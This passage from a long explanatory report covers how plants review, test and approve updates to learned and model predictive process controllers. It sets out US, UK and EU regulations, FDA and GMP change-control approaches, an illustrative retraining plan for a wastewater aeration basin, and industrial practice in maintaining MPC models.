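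Whether or not anything has changed, a team must update and revalidate the plant's process hazard analysis, its systematic study of what could go wrong, at least every five years. In the 1996 letter, OSHA said that a facility modified "more than slightly" may need revalidation sooner. A controller retrained every quarter could go through twenty versions between scheduled analyses. Even if each update is slight, the twentieth version might behave quite differently from the one the team studied.

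### How often late changes cause incidents

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet on control-system failures from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers 34 incidents. It attributes 20 percent of them primarily to changes made after commissioning, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The other primary causes are inadequate specification (44 percent), design and implementation (15 percent), operation and maintenance (15 percent), and installation and commissioning (6 percent). A second trade notice, *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, gives the same percentages and adds that HSE analysed 12 of the incidents in detail.

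Twenty percent of 34 incidents is about seven. If the 34 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would be roughly 10 to 37 percent. They probably weren't, since HSE used the case studies to show how obvious defects could have been prevented. The analysis is also unchanged from the first edition of 1995, although HSE considered the findings still valid in 2003.

The figures do not give a failure rate for changes, because nobody knows how many changes at the same plants caused no trouble. They are still a reason not to assume that a system that passed commissioning is safe to modify. The 44 percent for specification may matter more for learned controllers, because without an adequate description of what the controller should do, a plant has nothing to test a retrained version against.

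HSE's general advice for major-hazard sites resembles the US rule. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* advises sites to identify every proposed modification, investigate it technically and authorise it formally.

### The EPA rule and waterworks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people and the environment outside the plant. eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) repeats OSHA's management-of-change paragraph almost word for word and defines replacement in kind the same way. If a US butadiene column came under both rules, its operator could therefore use one review for both, and the argument about weights and specifications would be the same.

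The EPA applies that paragraph only to Program 3, its most demanding tier. A process above the EPA's chemical thresholds falls into Program 3 if it doesn't qualify for the lightest tier and either belongs to a listed industry, such as oil refining or parts of chemical manufacturing, or is already covered by OSHA's process safety rule. The listed industries do not include water supply or sewage treatment.

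The EPA rule covers waterworks mainly because they store chemicals such as chlorine for disinfection. Many municipal works are in Program 2, the middle tier, because federal OSHA standards generally do not cover municipal employees. Program 2 owners must repeat their hazard review after a "major change", which means a new process, new process equipment, a new regulated substance, altered chemistry that shifts the safe operating limits, or another alteration that introduces a new hazard. A retrained model that doses chlorine within the same limits would rarely meet that definition, so this provision may not require a waterworks to review an update that could need a formal review at a chemical plant.

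Neither tier covers the aeration basin. The discharge permit limits what the plant may release to the river, regardless of which controller version set the oxygen target. This gives the engineers a strong reason to test a candidate version, but the limit does not specify how to test it.

### Why safety-system standards usually leave the controller out

Stricter rules apply to safety instrumented systems, the formal name for the independent shutdown systems described earlier. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a 2004 US standard, ANSI/ISA-84.00.01, which adopted IEC 61511 with small changes. The quoted clause requires procedures for initiating, documenting, reviewing, implementing and approving modifications to such a system, again except for replacement in kind. IEC has since revised its standard, so the current wording may differ.

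These standards are not federal law in the United States, but they can matter under the process safety rule, which requires employers to document that equipment complies with recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices. OSHA (2000) called the 1996 predecessor of the US standard a national consensus standard.

A supervisory learned controller usually falls outside the modification clause because the safety shutdown does not depend on it. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for assessing major-hazard sites, includes an element in the safety-related system if the system needs it to perform the safety function. For example, the high-level trip on a column has to work regardless of how the level setpoint was chosen.

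If the controller has a safety role, engineers would find it hard to exempt an update from the safety system's modification procedure, because the update could directly affect the safety function. The controller has such a role if, for example, the safety analysis depends on it to prevent a dangerous condition or engineers let it change a trip setting.

Retraining can also undermine the safety calculation without touching the safety system. For a trip that acts only occasionally, engineers estimate the frequency of a dangerous event as

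frequency of dangerous events = frequency of demands × probability that the trip fails when needed

Suppose the current controller lets the column reach its trip limit once every ten years, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The estimated rate of dangerous events is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If a retrained controller runs closer to the limit to save energy and reaches it once every two years, the estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one in two hundred years. The risk is five times as high with the same shutdown hardware. A review of the retrained controller should therefore cover how often the trip is likely to be needed, even when the safety system's own change procedure does not apply.

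### Electricity rules protect the security settings

Operators of the North American high-voltage grid follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *A Tale of Two Baselines* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) treats CIP-010-4 as the established standard for managing the configuration of these operators' computer systems. NERC's successor text, *CIP-010-5*, has a narrower trigger than OSHA's. Utilities must authorise a change if it alters the behaviour of any cyber security control, such as network access rules, malicious-code protection, event logging or authentication.

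New weights alone would rarely change a plant's security controls. If a power station retrained a controller that trims combustion air, the boiler could behave quite differently while every password and firewall rule stayed the same. The update would probably need authorisation only if it came with other changes, such as new runtime software or a network connection to the vendor.

NERC's wording avoids the difficulty with replacement in kind because its trigger is a change in behaviour rather than a mismatch with a specification. A process safety rule worded the same way for the behaviour of process controls would cover almost every retraining.

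The successor text also contains testing rules that would suit a learned controller. For the systems whose failure would affect the grid most, utilities must test a change before using it in production. They may use a test environment that differs as little as possible from the real one if they record the remaining differences and how they accounted for them. The tests concern security controls, but the basin's engineers could keep the same kind of record for their simulator, noting, for example, that it models the new diffusers but not the food factory.

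Utilities must also verify the source and integrity of operating systems, firmware, software and patches before installing them, where the supplier provides a way to do so. The requirement does not specify whether a file of model weights counts as software. For a vendor-supplied model, the check would at least confirm that the installed file is the one the vendor sent, but it would not test how the new version controls the plant.

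### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the most direct official advice on learned models in plants. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers machine learning in systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including wastewater treatment.

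The agencies list model drift among the known risks. They advise operators to "regularly update and validate AI models for accuracy and effectiveness", and to validate and refine models in simulation before deployment. For testing in general, they recommend that operators start on dedicated test infrastructure, move to more realistic non-production systems that may include real hardware, and only then test in production.

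A cautious operator would follow a similar sequence for a new controller. The guidance does not specify how much of it to repeat after retraining. It names no trigger for revalidating an updated model, such as a new data set or a measured difference in actions, and it does not prescribe a return to shadow or advisory mode. An operator could follow the advice to validate regularly by rerunning a short accuracy test or by putting the controller back through the stages for six months.

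The agencies are more specific about the plant's fallback. They say operators should establish and maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and ensure that each AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. For the basin, an engineer might record the incumbent's normal range of ammonia readings and oxygen targets, and switch to a fixed oxygen target if the candidate left that range. However, a range recorded before the new diffusers were installed may no longer describe a healthy basin.

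CISA and the other agencies have a separate list of expectations for vendors. They want contracts to require explicit details of AI features, information about the origin of the models in a product, and control over which features the operator can disable. A vendor should also disclose any indication that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The list does not include telling the plant when a model has been retrained. A plant that buys its controller as a service would have to write that requirement into the contract itself, since it cannot start management of change for an update it does not know about.

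The agencies are more cautious about closed-loop AI control than the plants that already allow it. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. The advice is voluntary and, under its disclaimer, does not override existing legal obligations. So a US chemical plant that followed every recommendation would still have to decide under paragraph (l) whether its retrained controller was a replacement in kind.

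## Can a series of updates be approved in advance?

The US process safety rule requires employers to review each change before they make it. A plant that retrains its controller every quarter would repeat much the same review four times a year. The alternative is a pre-approved change plan, which sets out which updates the engineers may make, how they must test each one and what results it must achieve. Reviewers approve the plan once, and updates that stay within it do not go back to them.

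The EU's AI Act and US medical-device law both allow something like advance approval for a series of updates. European drug inspectors have drafted a rule that is stricter about learning systems but more detailed about retesting. None of these was written for aeration basins, but a plant can borrow from all of them.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Before such a system goes on the market or into service, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including risk management, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the current user keeps using the modified system (Article 43(4), reproduced by SpringLex), so a utility could not avoid the assessment by keeping a retrained controller in-house.

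Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, quote the definition in Article 3(23). It covers changes made after a system enters service, and its logic is roughly

substantial = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR alters the intended purpose)

The wording also permits a stricter reading, in which a new purpose always counts as substantial, planned or not. Retraining rarely changes the purpose, so the other two conditions matter more. The threshold for affecting compliance seems low, because *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. Its example is a new operating system, so new weights can probably count too.

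Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The basin's engineers instead collect a year of data, retrain the controller offline and install the result. The exception may not cover their updates, but those updates are probably not substantial either, because the general definition of a substantial change excludes any planned change, automatic or not. It would also be odd for the law to treat a controller that updates itself overnight more leniently than one whose engineers test every version.

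Planning the change is hard because the provider must determine both the procedure and the system's performance in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how far a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. They were writing about general-purpose models, but they say the difficulty applies to deep learning in general. It seems to apply to controllers as well, since the ten Industrial Benchmark policies trained on the same records behaved differently.

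Engineers cannot predict what the next set of weights will do, but they can commit in advance to discarding any version that fails specified tests. A plan with this commitment sets a minimum performance for the versions that reach the plant, at least in the situations the tests cover.

The Act leaves the details to guidelines on substantial modification, which the European Commission must develop under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, operators must anticipate the conditions under which a modification will trigger new obligations. Unless the guidelines cover planned offline retraining, a provider that depends on it will have to interpret the definition of substantial modification itself.

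A plant that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk controller takes over the provider's duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the vendor must then normally give the plant technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A plant could usefully ask for the same things in a contract even where the Act does not apply.

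### Which plant controllers are high-risk?

The high-risk list in Annex III of the Act includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That category does not include chemical production or office cooling. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as certain equipment that requires third-party assessment.

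The July amendment redefined a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, but a separate paragraph includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety.

At a drinking-water works, a learned controller that schedules pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap would probably fall outside the definition, unless a bad schedule could leave the mains without pressure. A learned controller that doses chlorine would probably fall inside it, because its purpose is to make the water safe and a wrong dose could harm people. Marketing the chlorine controller as a way to save chemicals would not change the consequences of a failure. An independent monitor that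 stops the supply when chlorine is too high or too low might change them, but the definition leaves unclear how much credit to give such a monitor.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, two months before the new definition. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, reports that the draft treats an infrastructure system as high-risk only if its user is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive and the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. This excludes systems that only optimise performance or cost. The final guidelines will have to reconcile that exclusion with the new paragraph on dangerous failures.

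The draft's examples for utilities include:

| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | An AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system; prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance for pipelines that have independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot intervene |
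| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts for grid optimisation |

None of these systems writes setpoints to a process. The closest comparison in the draft is from road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but a platform that analyses traffic without triggering any change is not. The European Commission similarly leaves out a tool that warns grid operators of outages, because it does not act by itself and only gives them more options. That argument might apply to a learned controller in advisory mode, but would stop applying once the controller was given closed-loop authority, even if its weights stayed the same.

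The aeration controller is probably not high-risk, because it helps treat sewage rather than supply water, and its main purpose is to meet the discharge permit cheaply. This would be less clear if the plant discharged just upstream of a drinking-water intake.

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. The supporting technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, has come out and the rest are in development.

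Controllers already in service when the rules start to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The European Union does not say whether retraining is such a change. Retraining the same network arguably leaves its design unchanged, which resembles the argument for calling new weights a replacement in kind. Some operators may therefore install controllers before the deadline and put off larger improvements. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change, which could affect municipal waterworks.

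### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats patients counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added an alternative in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

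The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes what a plan for AI software should contain. The manufacturer first lists the planned modifications, which should be few, specific and possible to verify. For software that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, an entry might read "retrain to maintain accuracy on images from two additional camera models". The device must keep its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to turn this software into a test for heart disease.

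A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data and keep training data separate from test data, what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the model may change. It also gives the performance measures, the statistical analysis, the acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update, informing users and monitoring the result. If a retrained version misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer does not release it under the plan.

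The last part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each modification and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also covers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. Repeatedly retraining a controller raises the same concern, because many small changes can add up.

Suppose a plant accepts any candidate that uses at most 2 percent more power than the incumbent. Eight successive updates could each pass and together raise consumption by about 17 percent, since 1.02⁸ ≈ 1.17. Section 515C partly guards against a similar drift between products. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one may use only the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. A plant could likewise compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the incumbent.

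A plant could adopt the form of the FDA plan fairly easily, but the FDA would not review it. A device manufacturer has to convince that outside agency before using its plan, whereas the same plant managers might write, approve and use a plan for their own controller. At a US plant under the process safety rule, the plan could supply much of the paperwork for each management-of-change review, but the employer would still have to consider every change before making it.

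### The draft annex for drug factories

Drug manufacturers follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules for making medicines consistently and keeping records that prove it. The EU's GMP guide may soon have an annex on AI. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency's working group drafted it with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

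PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models trained on data and used in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that are both static (their parameters stay fixed during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), so it excludes continuously learning and probabilistic models from these applications.

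A controller that engineers retrain every quarter can still count as static, because its weights stay fixed between updates. SciLife, a software vendor, interprets the draft this way and describes a retrained model as a controlled change that needs an impact assessment and any necessary retesting.

The ban on probabilistic outputs would be harder for some learned controllers to comply with. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, for example, occasionally took exploratory actions, so identical readings could lead to different setpoints. A plant could make the controller deterministic and schedule experiments separately to keep the training value of exploration.

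The draft's change-control clause requires a manufacturer to document any change to the model, the computer system around it or the process that uses it, and to evaluate whether the model needs retesting. The manufacturer must fully justify any decision not to retest. If the clause had applied to the aeration basin, it would have required an evaluation when the plant replaced the diffusers, even if the model's weights had not changed. The manufacturer must also regularly check the model's performance and whether its inputs are still within the tested range.

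Several testing clauses would also suit a plant. The manufacturer has to approve the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The criteria may differ between subgroups, such as types of defect, and the test set must contain enough examples of each. For a controller, the subgroups could be storms, cold weather and failed instruments.

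The model's developers should never have had access to test data taken from a shared pool. The manufacturer must also record how often it has used each test set, because with repeated use a poor version can pass by luck. If twenty poor versions each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

The annex is not yet in force. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that the public consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and that the annex was still a draft in August 2026. The European Medicines Agency has reopened the question of which models to exclude. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 because respondents had supported potentially allowing technologies such as generative AI. The agency asked experts about guardrails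 and other ways to control the risks of adaptive and probabilistic models.

SciLife reports that the workshop took place and did not amend the draft. The final annex may be more permissive, but for now a drug manufacturer planning a critical controller would be wise to assume that the weights must stay fixed between reviewed updates.

### Why a controller needs a different retest

Much of Annex 22 suits a classifier, such as a model that detects cracks in photographs of glass vials. Experts label a set of photographs once, and engineers can run every new version on the same set. The model's output doesn't change the photographs, so the engineers can directly compare how many cracked vials each version misses.

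A controller affects the readings it receives later. Suppose the incumbent keeps the basin's ammonia concentration at 2.0 milligrams per litre with an oxygen target of 1.6, and the candidate would choose 1.2. If the lower target let ammonia rise by 0.1 every fifteen minutes, the concentration would reach 2.8 after two hours. But the incumbent's log shows 2.0 throughout, so replaying it to the candidate shows neither the rise nor whether the candidate would have responded by adding air.

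The log has no equivalent of the experts' labels either. It records what happened at a target of 1.6, but not whether 1.4 would have been better. A test that marked the candidate wrong whenever it disagreed with the incumbent would reject improvements along with mistakes.

Replaying a fixed set of records is still useful for some checks, such as finding a wrong unit or a missing input. If the controller contains a prediction model, engineers can also measure the model's accuracy on records they kept out of training, much as they would with a classifier. This test does not show how the controller will act on the predictions. Durkin and colleagues found that the network that fit recorded costs better was the less reliable guide to actions.

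Engineers can test the controller's behaviour over time by running both versions through the same simulated scenario. A storm scenario would specify the inflow, the water temperature and perhaps a probe failure at a certain hour. The simulator would then calculate the ammonia that results from each version's actions, so the two versions' readings would soon differ even though the storm is the same.

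Using simulated tests is in tension with Annex 22, which advises against generated test data unless the manufacturer fully justifies it. That caution is reasonable for simulators too, because if engineers fit the simulator and the candidate to the same records, both may contain the same error, and the candidate could pass because of it. A plant that uses simulated tests should therefore check the simulator against separate records, preferably from periods when the oxygen target changed.

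### A change plan for the aeration basin

The plan below is an example for the invented wastewater plant. Its numbers are not recommendations and do not come from any standard. The "reference version" is the last version that passed a full validation.

| Item | Entry in the illustrative plan |
|---|---|
| Permitted update | New weights, at most once a quarter, for the same purpose |
| Data window | The latest 12 to 24 months, including a winter, all recorded with the present diffusers. Engineers set aside one week in five for testing before training begins. |
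| Frozen items | Inputs and units; network structure; training code, settings and random seed; cost function; oxygen limits of 0.8 and 2.5 milligrams per litre; fifteen-minute interval; base-layer loops |
| Tests | Replay of the set-aside weeks; 40 simulated scenarios, including storms, a cold weekend with heavy load, factory discharges and a failed ammonia probe; a repeat of all 40 with the simulated basin responding 50 percent more strongly to the controller's moves |
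| Pass marks | No input errors in the replay; no breach of the ammonia limit where the incumbent avoided one; peak ammonia in each scenario at most 5 percent above the lower of the incumbent's and the reference version's; average blower power at most 2 percent above the reference version's; no growing oscillation |
| Exclusions | New diffusers or blowers; a new or rescaled sensor; a new industrial discharge; a change to any frozen item; any update made in response to a permit breach |
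| Attempts and expiry | One candidate per quarter may take the final tests. The plan expires after four updates or one year. |

Fixing the seed and allowing one attempt prevents the engineers from retraining until a controller passes. The reference version limits the slow decline that comparison with the incumbent alone would permit. The repeat with a stronger plant response checks the stability margin. In the earlier one-measurement example, the incumbent had a gain of 1.5 and the loop became unstable at 2. Making the plant response 50 percent stronger has the same effect as raising the gain to 2.25, so even that incumbent would fail.

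Suppose the next candidate uses 3 percent less power than the reference version. In the storm scenario, ammonia peaks at 4.2 milligrams per litre, compared with 3.8 for both the incumbent and the reference version. The candidate's peak is within the permit limit of 5 but about 10.5 percent higher than the other two, so the candidate fails and the incumbent stays in control. If the engineers think the power saving is worth the higher peak, they would have to argue for a different pass mark in a new review instead of changing it after seeing the result.

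The plan would not cover the retraining the basin's engineers want to do now. The plant replaced its diffusers during the year, so some of the records describe the old equipment. The food factory is also a new industrial discharge, so this update needs its own review. Once the update has passed and the plant has recorded a full year with the new diffusers, the engineers could use the plan for quarterly refits. In the meantime, last winter's storm can still serve as a test, because the simulator uses only its inflow and load, which did not depend on the diffusers.

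Stricter exclusions make the plan easier to approve but less useful, since new equipment and new discharges are among the main reasons for retraining. The engineers could later widen the plan to include a range of factory discharges they have already tested, but they could hardly include a diffuser whose behaviour they have not yet measured.

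## How have plants updated controllers already in service?

The aeration basin's change plan is invented, but refineries and chemical plants have been updating real controllers for decades. Model predictive control (MPC) reached industry around 1980, and its process models have to be replaced as plants change. Engineers retest the plant, fit a new model, compare it with the old one and watch the controller closely when it takes over. Accounts of updates to learned controllers are much rarer. In the best documented case, DeepMind and Google retrained a cooling controller every day. Yokogawa promotes its ENEOS controller partly on how little retraining it needs.

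### How long an MPC model lasts

Without upkeep, many MPC installations lose much of their value within two or three years. Hydrocarbon Processing's *APC maintenance scheduling* cites several articles reporting that, after 18 to 24 months, more than half of advanced process control installations, which include MPC, either perform no better than the plant did before or are gone. A main reason is that the process drifts away from the model. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* says MPC commonly delivers only half its original value within three years, and that plants often start a project much like the original within five years. According to Control Global, plants that skip regular model maintenance turn off about 65 percent of their projects in the second and third years.

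These articles draw on earlier publications, possibly the same few, so they are weaker evidence than three separate surveys would be. Uptime figures look better, with Oil & Gas Journal also reporting averages of 86 percent in a Shell survey and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants. But a controller can be on and still do very little. *MPC* (2009), by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, describes how operators who don't trust an MPC sometimes "pinch" it by setting the upper and lower limits on a control move so close together that the controller can hardly change anything.

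### Noticing that the model is wrong

Model-plant mismatch is the gap between the model and the plant's actual behaviour. It can be hard to see because MPC routinely corrects for steady errors. If the model predicts 2.0 milligrams of ammonia per litre and the probe reads 2.3, the software typically adds 0.3 to its later predictions. This removes a constant offset but doesn't fix a wrong estimate of what a control move does, so engineers have to look at how the plant responds to those moves.

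The oil company Saudi Aramco monitors more than 100 model predictive controllers at 20 facilities, according to *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015). Every day or week, site engineers check how much of the time each controller runs and whether its variables are stuck at their limits. A small central group checks the quality of the models every month or quarter. The US refiner Tesoro planned to track model quality online to judge when a plant needed retesting, according to Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling*.

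Plants appear to retest when performance falls or equipment changes, and seldom on a fixed schedule. Poor performance doesn't always call for a new model. For example, a sticking valve can make a base-layer loop oscillate and upset the MPC above it, and the plant then needs to repair the valve.

### Retesting the plant

To measure what a control move does, engineers make one deliberately and record the response. This is a step test. Suppose the basin's engineers raise the oxygen target by an amount Δu and ammonia starts to change after a delay θ. A simple model of the response is

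change in ammonia = K × Δu × (1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ))

where t is the time since the step, the gain K is the eventual change in ammonia per unit of oxygen target, and the time constant τ sets how quickly ammonia approaches its new level. With a step of 0.4 milligrams per litre, a gain of −1.5, a delay of half an hour and a time constant of two hours, ammonia eventually falls by 0.6. It has fallen by about 0.38 after two and a half hours.

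Forbes and colleagues say practitioners commonly prefer this simple form even when a more complex one would fit better. The engineers who commissioned an MPC have often left by the time it needs updating, but their replacements can still judge whether a gain, a delay and a time constant are plausible. If a refit produced a gain of +0.3, the model would predict that more oxygen raises ammonia, and anyone who knew the plant would reject it.

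Real tests use many steps of different lengths. Darby and colleagues suggest varying them between about 10 and 125 percent of the time the process takes to settle, with an average of a third. If the basin's ammonia settles in nine hours, the steps would last from 54 minutes to about 11 hours and average three hours. They should also be large enough to make the response six times as large as the noise. A wastewater plant close to its permit limit might not be able to make steps that large.

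Until the mid-1990s, engineers usually tested plants by switching the controller off and moving one input at a time by hand. Closed-loop testing, which spread in the early 2000s, adds small steps while the controller keeps running. These steps supply the variation that ordinary closed-loop logs lack. Forbes and colleagues describe a closed-loop test at a Saudi Aramco refinery on a catalytic reformer, which upgrades petrol components. The software moved seven inputs at once for about four days, much less time than the original open-loop test. Engineers began fitting models after the first day. Engineers at Tesoro reviewed model quality every six hours, and one advised letting operators shrink or block a step.

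Even small test steps disturb production and require operators to watch the process. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) therefore proposes correcting the model from operating data without test signals, though it acknowledges that re-identifying the model still relies on them.

### Checking the new model before it takes over

Engineers can replace part of an MPC's model. Darby and colleagues recommend building the model from a separate submodel for each reactor or column, so after a change to one column, engineers may need to retest only that column.

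Forbes and colleagues list three checks on a new model: how uncertain its estimates are, how well it predicts, and how it compares with the previous model. Commercial software usually does the first two, and engineers make the comparison with the old model themselves. One package ranks each fitted response from 1 (best) to 5. The controllers that Forbes and colleagues describe did not use the uncertainty estimates directly, so an engineer who doubted a model could only make the controller more cautious or leave that model out.

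Small errors in gains can matter a great deal when two inputs have nearly the same effects. Suppose moves u₁ and u₂ change two product measurements as follows:

y₁ = u₁ + 0.95u₂

y₂ = 0.95u₁ + u₂

To raise y₁ by 1 and leave y₂ alone, the controller must move u₁ by 10.3 and u₂ by −9.7. Suppose a refit estimates both 0.95 gains as 0.98, an error of about 3 percent. The controller then calculates moves of 25.3 and −24.7, which on the real plant would raise y₁ by 1.74 and lower y₂ by 0.76. Feedback and limits on the moves would prevent some of the damage, but Darby and colleagues warn that such gain errors can cause cycling or instability.

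They add that the problem usually appears when the controller's main control moves have reached their limits and it must use weaker ones. An updated MPC could therefore run well for weeks before a hot day or a high feed rate exposes the error. One remedy is to fix the ratio between the gains so that the optimiser stops trying to move the two measurements separately.

A simulation can catch cruder mistakes. In Control Global's *Model Predictive Control*, Darby recommends using the MPC's built-in simulator, where a wrong gain may show up as a valve settling in the wrong direction. Engineers can then run the controller in shadow mode. *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control*, a 2023 presentation at ICALEPCS, a conference on control systems for large physics experiments, describes this step for an MPC in its first commissioning. The team tested the MPC against a simulator, then ran it in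 shadow mode on live process data, and later had it control a simulated plant driven by live data. The same sequence would work for an update.

### Putting the new model into control

By 2015 most MPC packages could download a new model straight into a running controller, according to Forbes and colleagues. They warn that downloading the model is not enough. Engineers should also closely examine any model with a strong effect on the plant and identify the physical change that explains how it differs from the old one. If the basin's new model needs 15 percent less air for the same oxygen, the engineers should be able to attribute that to the new diffusers. If they can't, the difference may come from a faulty probe.

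Darby and colleagues say that commissioning an MPC typically takes two to three weeks, and that work on the models accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the effort. Engineers switch the controller on, watch how it handles disturbances and limits, and change gains or whole submodels if necessary. A partial update should take less time. Some conditions occur only in certain seasons, so even careful commissioning leaves part of the operating range untested.

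Engineers can give an updated controller a few manipulated variables at a time, each with narrow limits, and widen the limits if the plant responds as predicted. However, Forbes and colleagues note that when some variables are missing from a large MPC, it optimises again with the rest and may move them in unexpected ways. Good behaviour with three of ten valves connected is therefore only limited evidence of how the controller will behave with all ten. Several smaller MPCs would make gradual updates easier because engineers could update one and leave the others running.

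### How much of the updating is automatic

Vendors have automated most of the steps except the decision to install. In Engineer Live's *adaptive process control delivers greater profit*, AspenTech says its Adaptive Process Control software makes small test moves in the background, removes bad data and fits candidate models for an engineer to review. The company claims a 25 percent saving in maintenance costs and a 10 percent increase in total benefits over four years.

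Forbes worked for Honeywell, another vendor, but he and his colleagues argued for keeping that engineer. When they wrote, automatic data selection was not yet mature, and automatic delay estimates were sometimes wrong. They also saw little need for speed, since most chemical processes do not change quickly or often.

Some controllers change models automatically, but only among models that engineers have already prepared. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine that makes several grades of paper. Engineers fit a model and tune the controller for each group of grades with similar weights, and the MPC switches between them when the grade changes. Engineers could prepare summer and winter models for a wastewater plant in the same way.

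In office buildings, the cost of fitting models is a stronger reason to automate. Khatavkar, Rockett and colleagues estimate in *A Bootstrapped Automated Pipeline for Developing Model Predictive Controllers for Non-domestic Buildings* that model generation consumes about 75 percent of a model predictive control project's budget. They propose starting with a cheap, quickly fitted model and improving it through repeated closed-loop tests that keep the indoor climate under control. The fullest published account of frequent retraining comes from cooling plants.

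### A cooling controller retrained every day

In the two cooling trials that Luo and colleagues reported in 2022, the team retrained the prediction networks daily on data up to and including the most recent day. The learned controller alternated days with a rule-based one from Trane, the building-controls company that took part. Each trial lasted three months, so the learned controller ran the plant for roughly 45 days at each site, normally with newer weights each time it resumed control. The paper describes no return to shadow or advisory mode between updates.

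Successive versions probably became more alike as the trial went on, because each day's 288 five-minute records were a proportionally smaller addition to the training data. After the learned controller had run the plant for ten days, another day would add 10 percent to its own records, and after forty days only 2.5 percent. The paper describes daily training on all the data collected so far, but elsewhere it reports training only on data from the learned controller's own days. The team may have changed its practice during the trials.

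Several safeguards made such frequent updates less risky. The fixed limits on setpoints stayed in force whatever the networks predicted. Control returned automatically to the rule-based system if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Trane and the developers could each disable the learned controller by hand, but only Trane could switch it back on. The team also regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the rule-based one. The plants could tolerate small, occasional breaches of the limits on their condition, though such breaches would be harder to accept at a chemical plant.

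### Why prediction error missed a useless model

Early versions of the model predicted energy use well but did not account for the controller's actions, a serious fault that the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal.

The historical records came from the rule-based controller, which often chose the same settings. If it always cooled the water to 44°F, a model could predict the plant's energy use from the weather and the building's load alone. The model would look accurate when tested on other records from the same plant, because the setpoint is 44°F in those too. But it would predict the same energy use at 43, 44 and 45°F, so the optimiser would have no basis for choosing between them.

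Luo and colleagues therefore tested how changing an action affected the predictions. They worked out the expected effects from expert knowledge and historical data. For example, in similar weather, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons, so the tests had to allow for that reversal.

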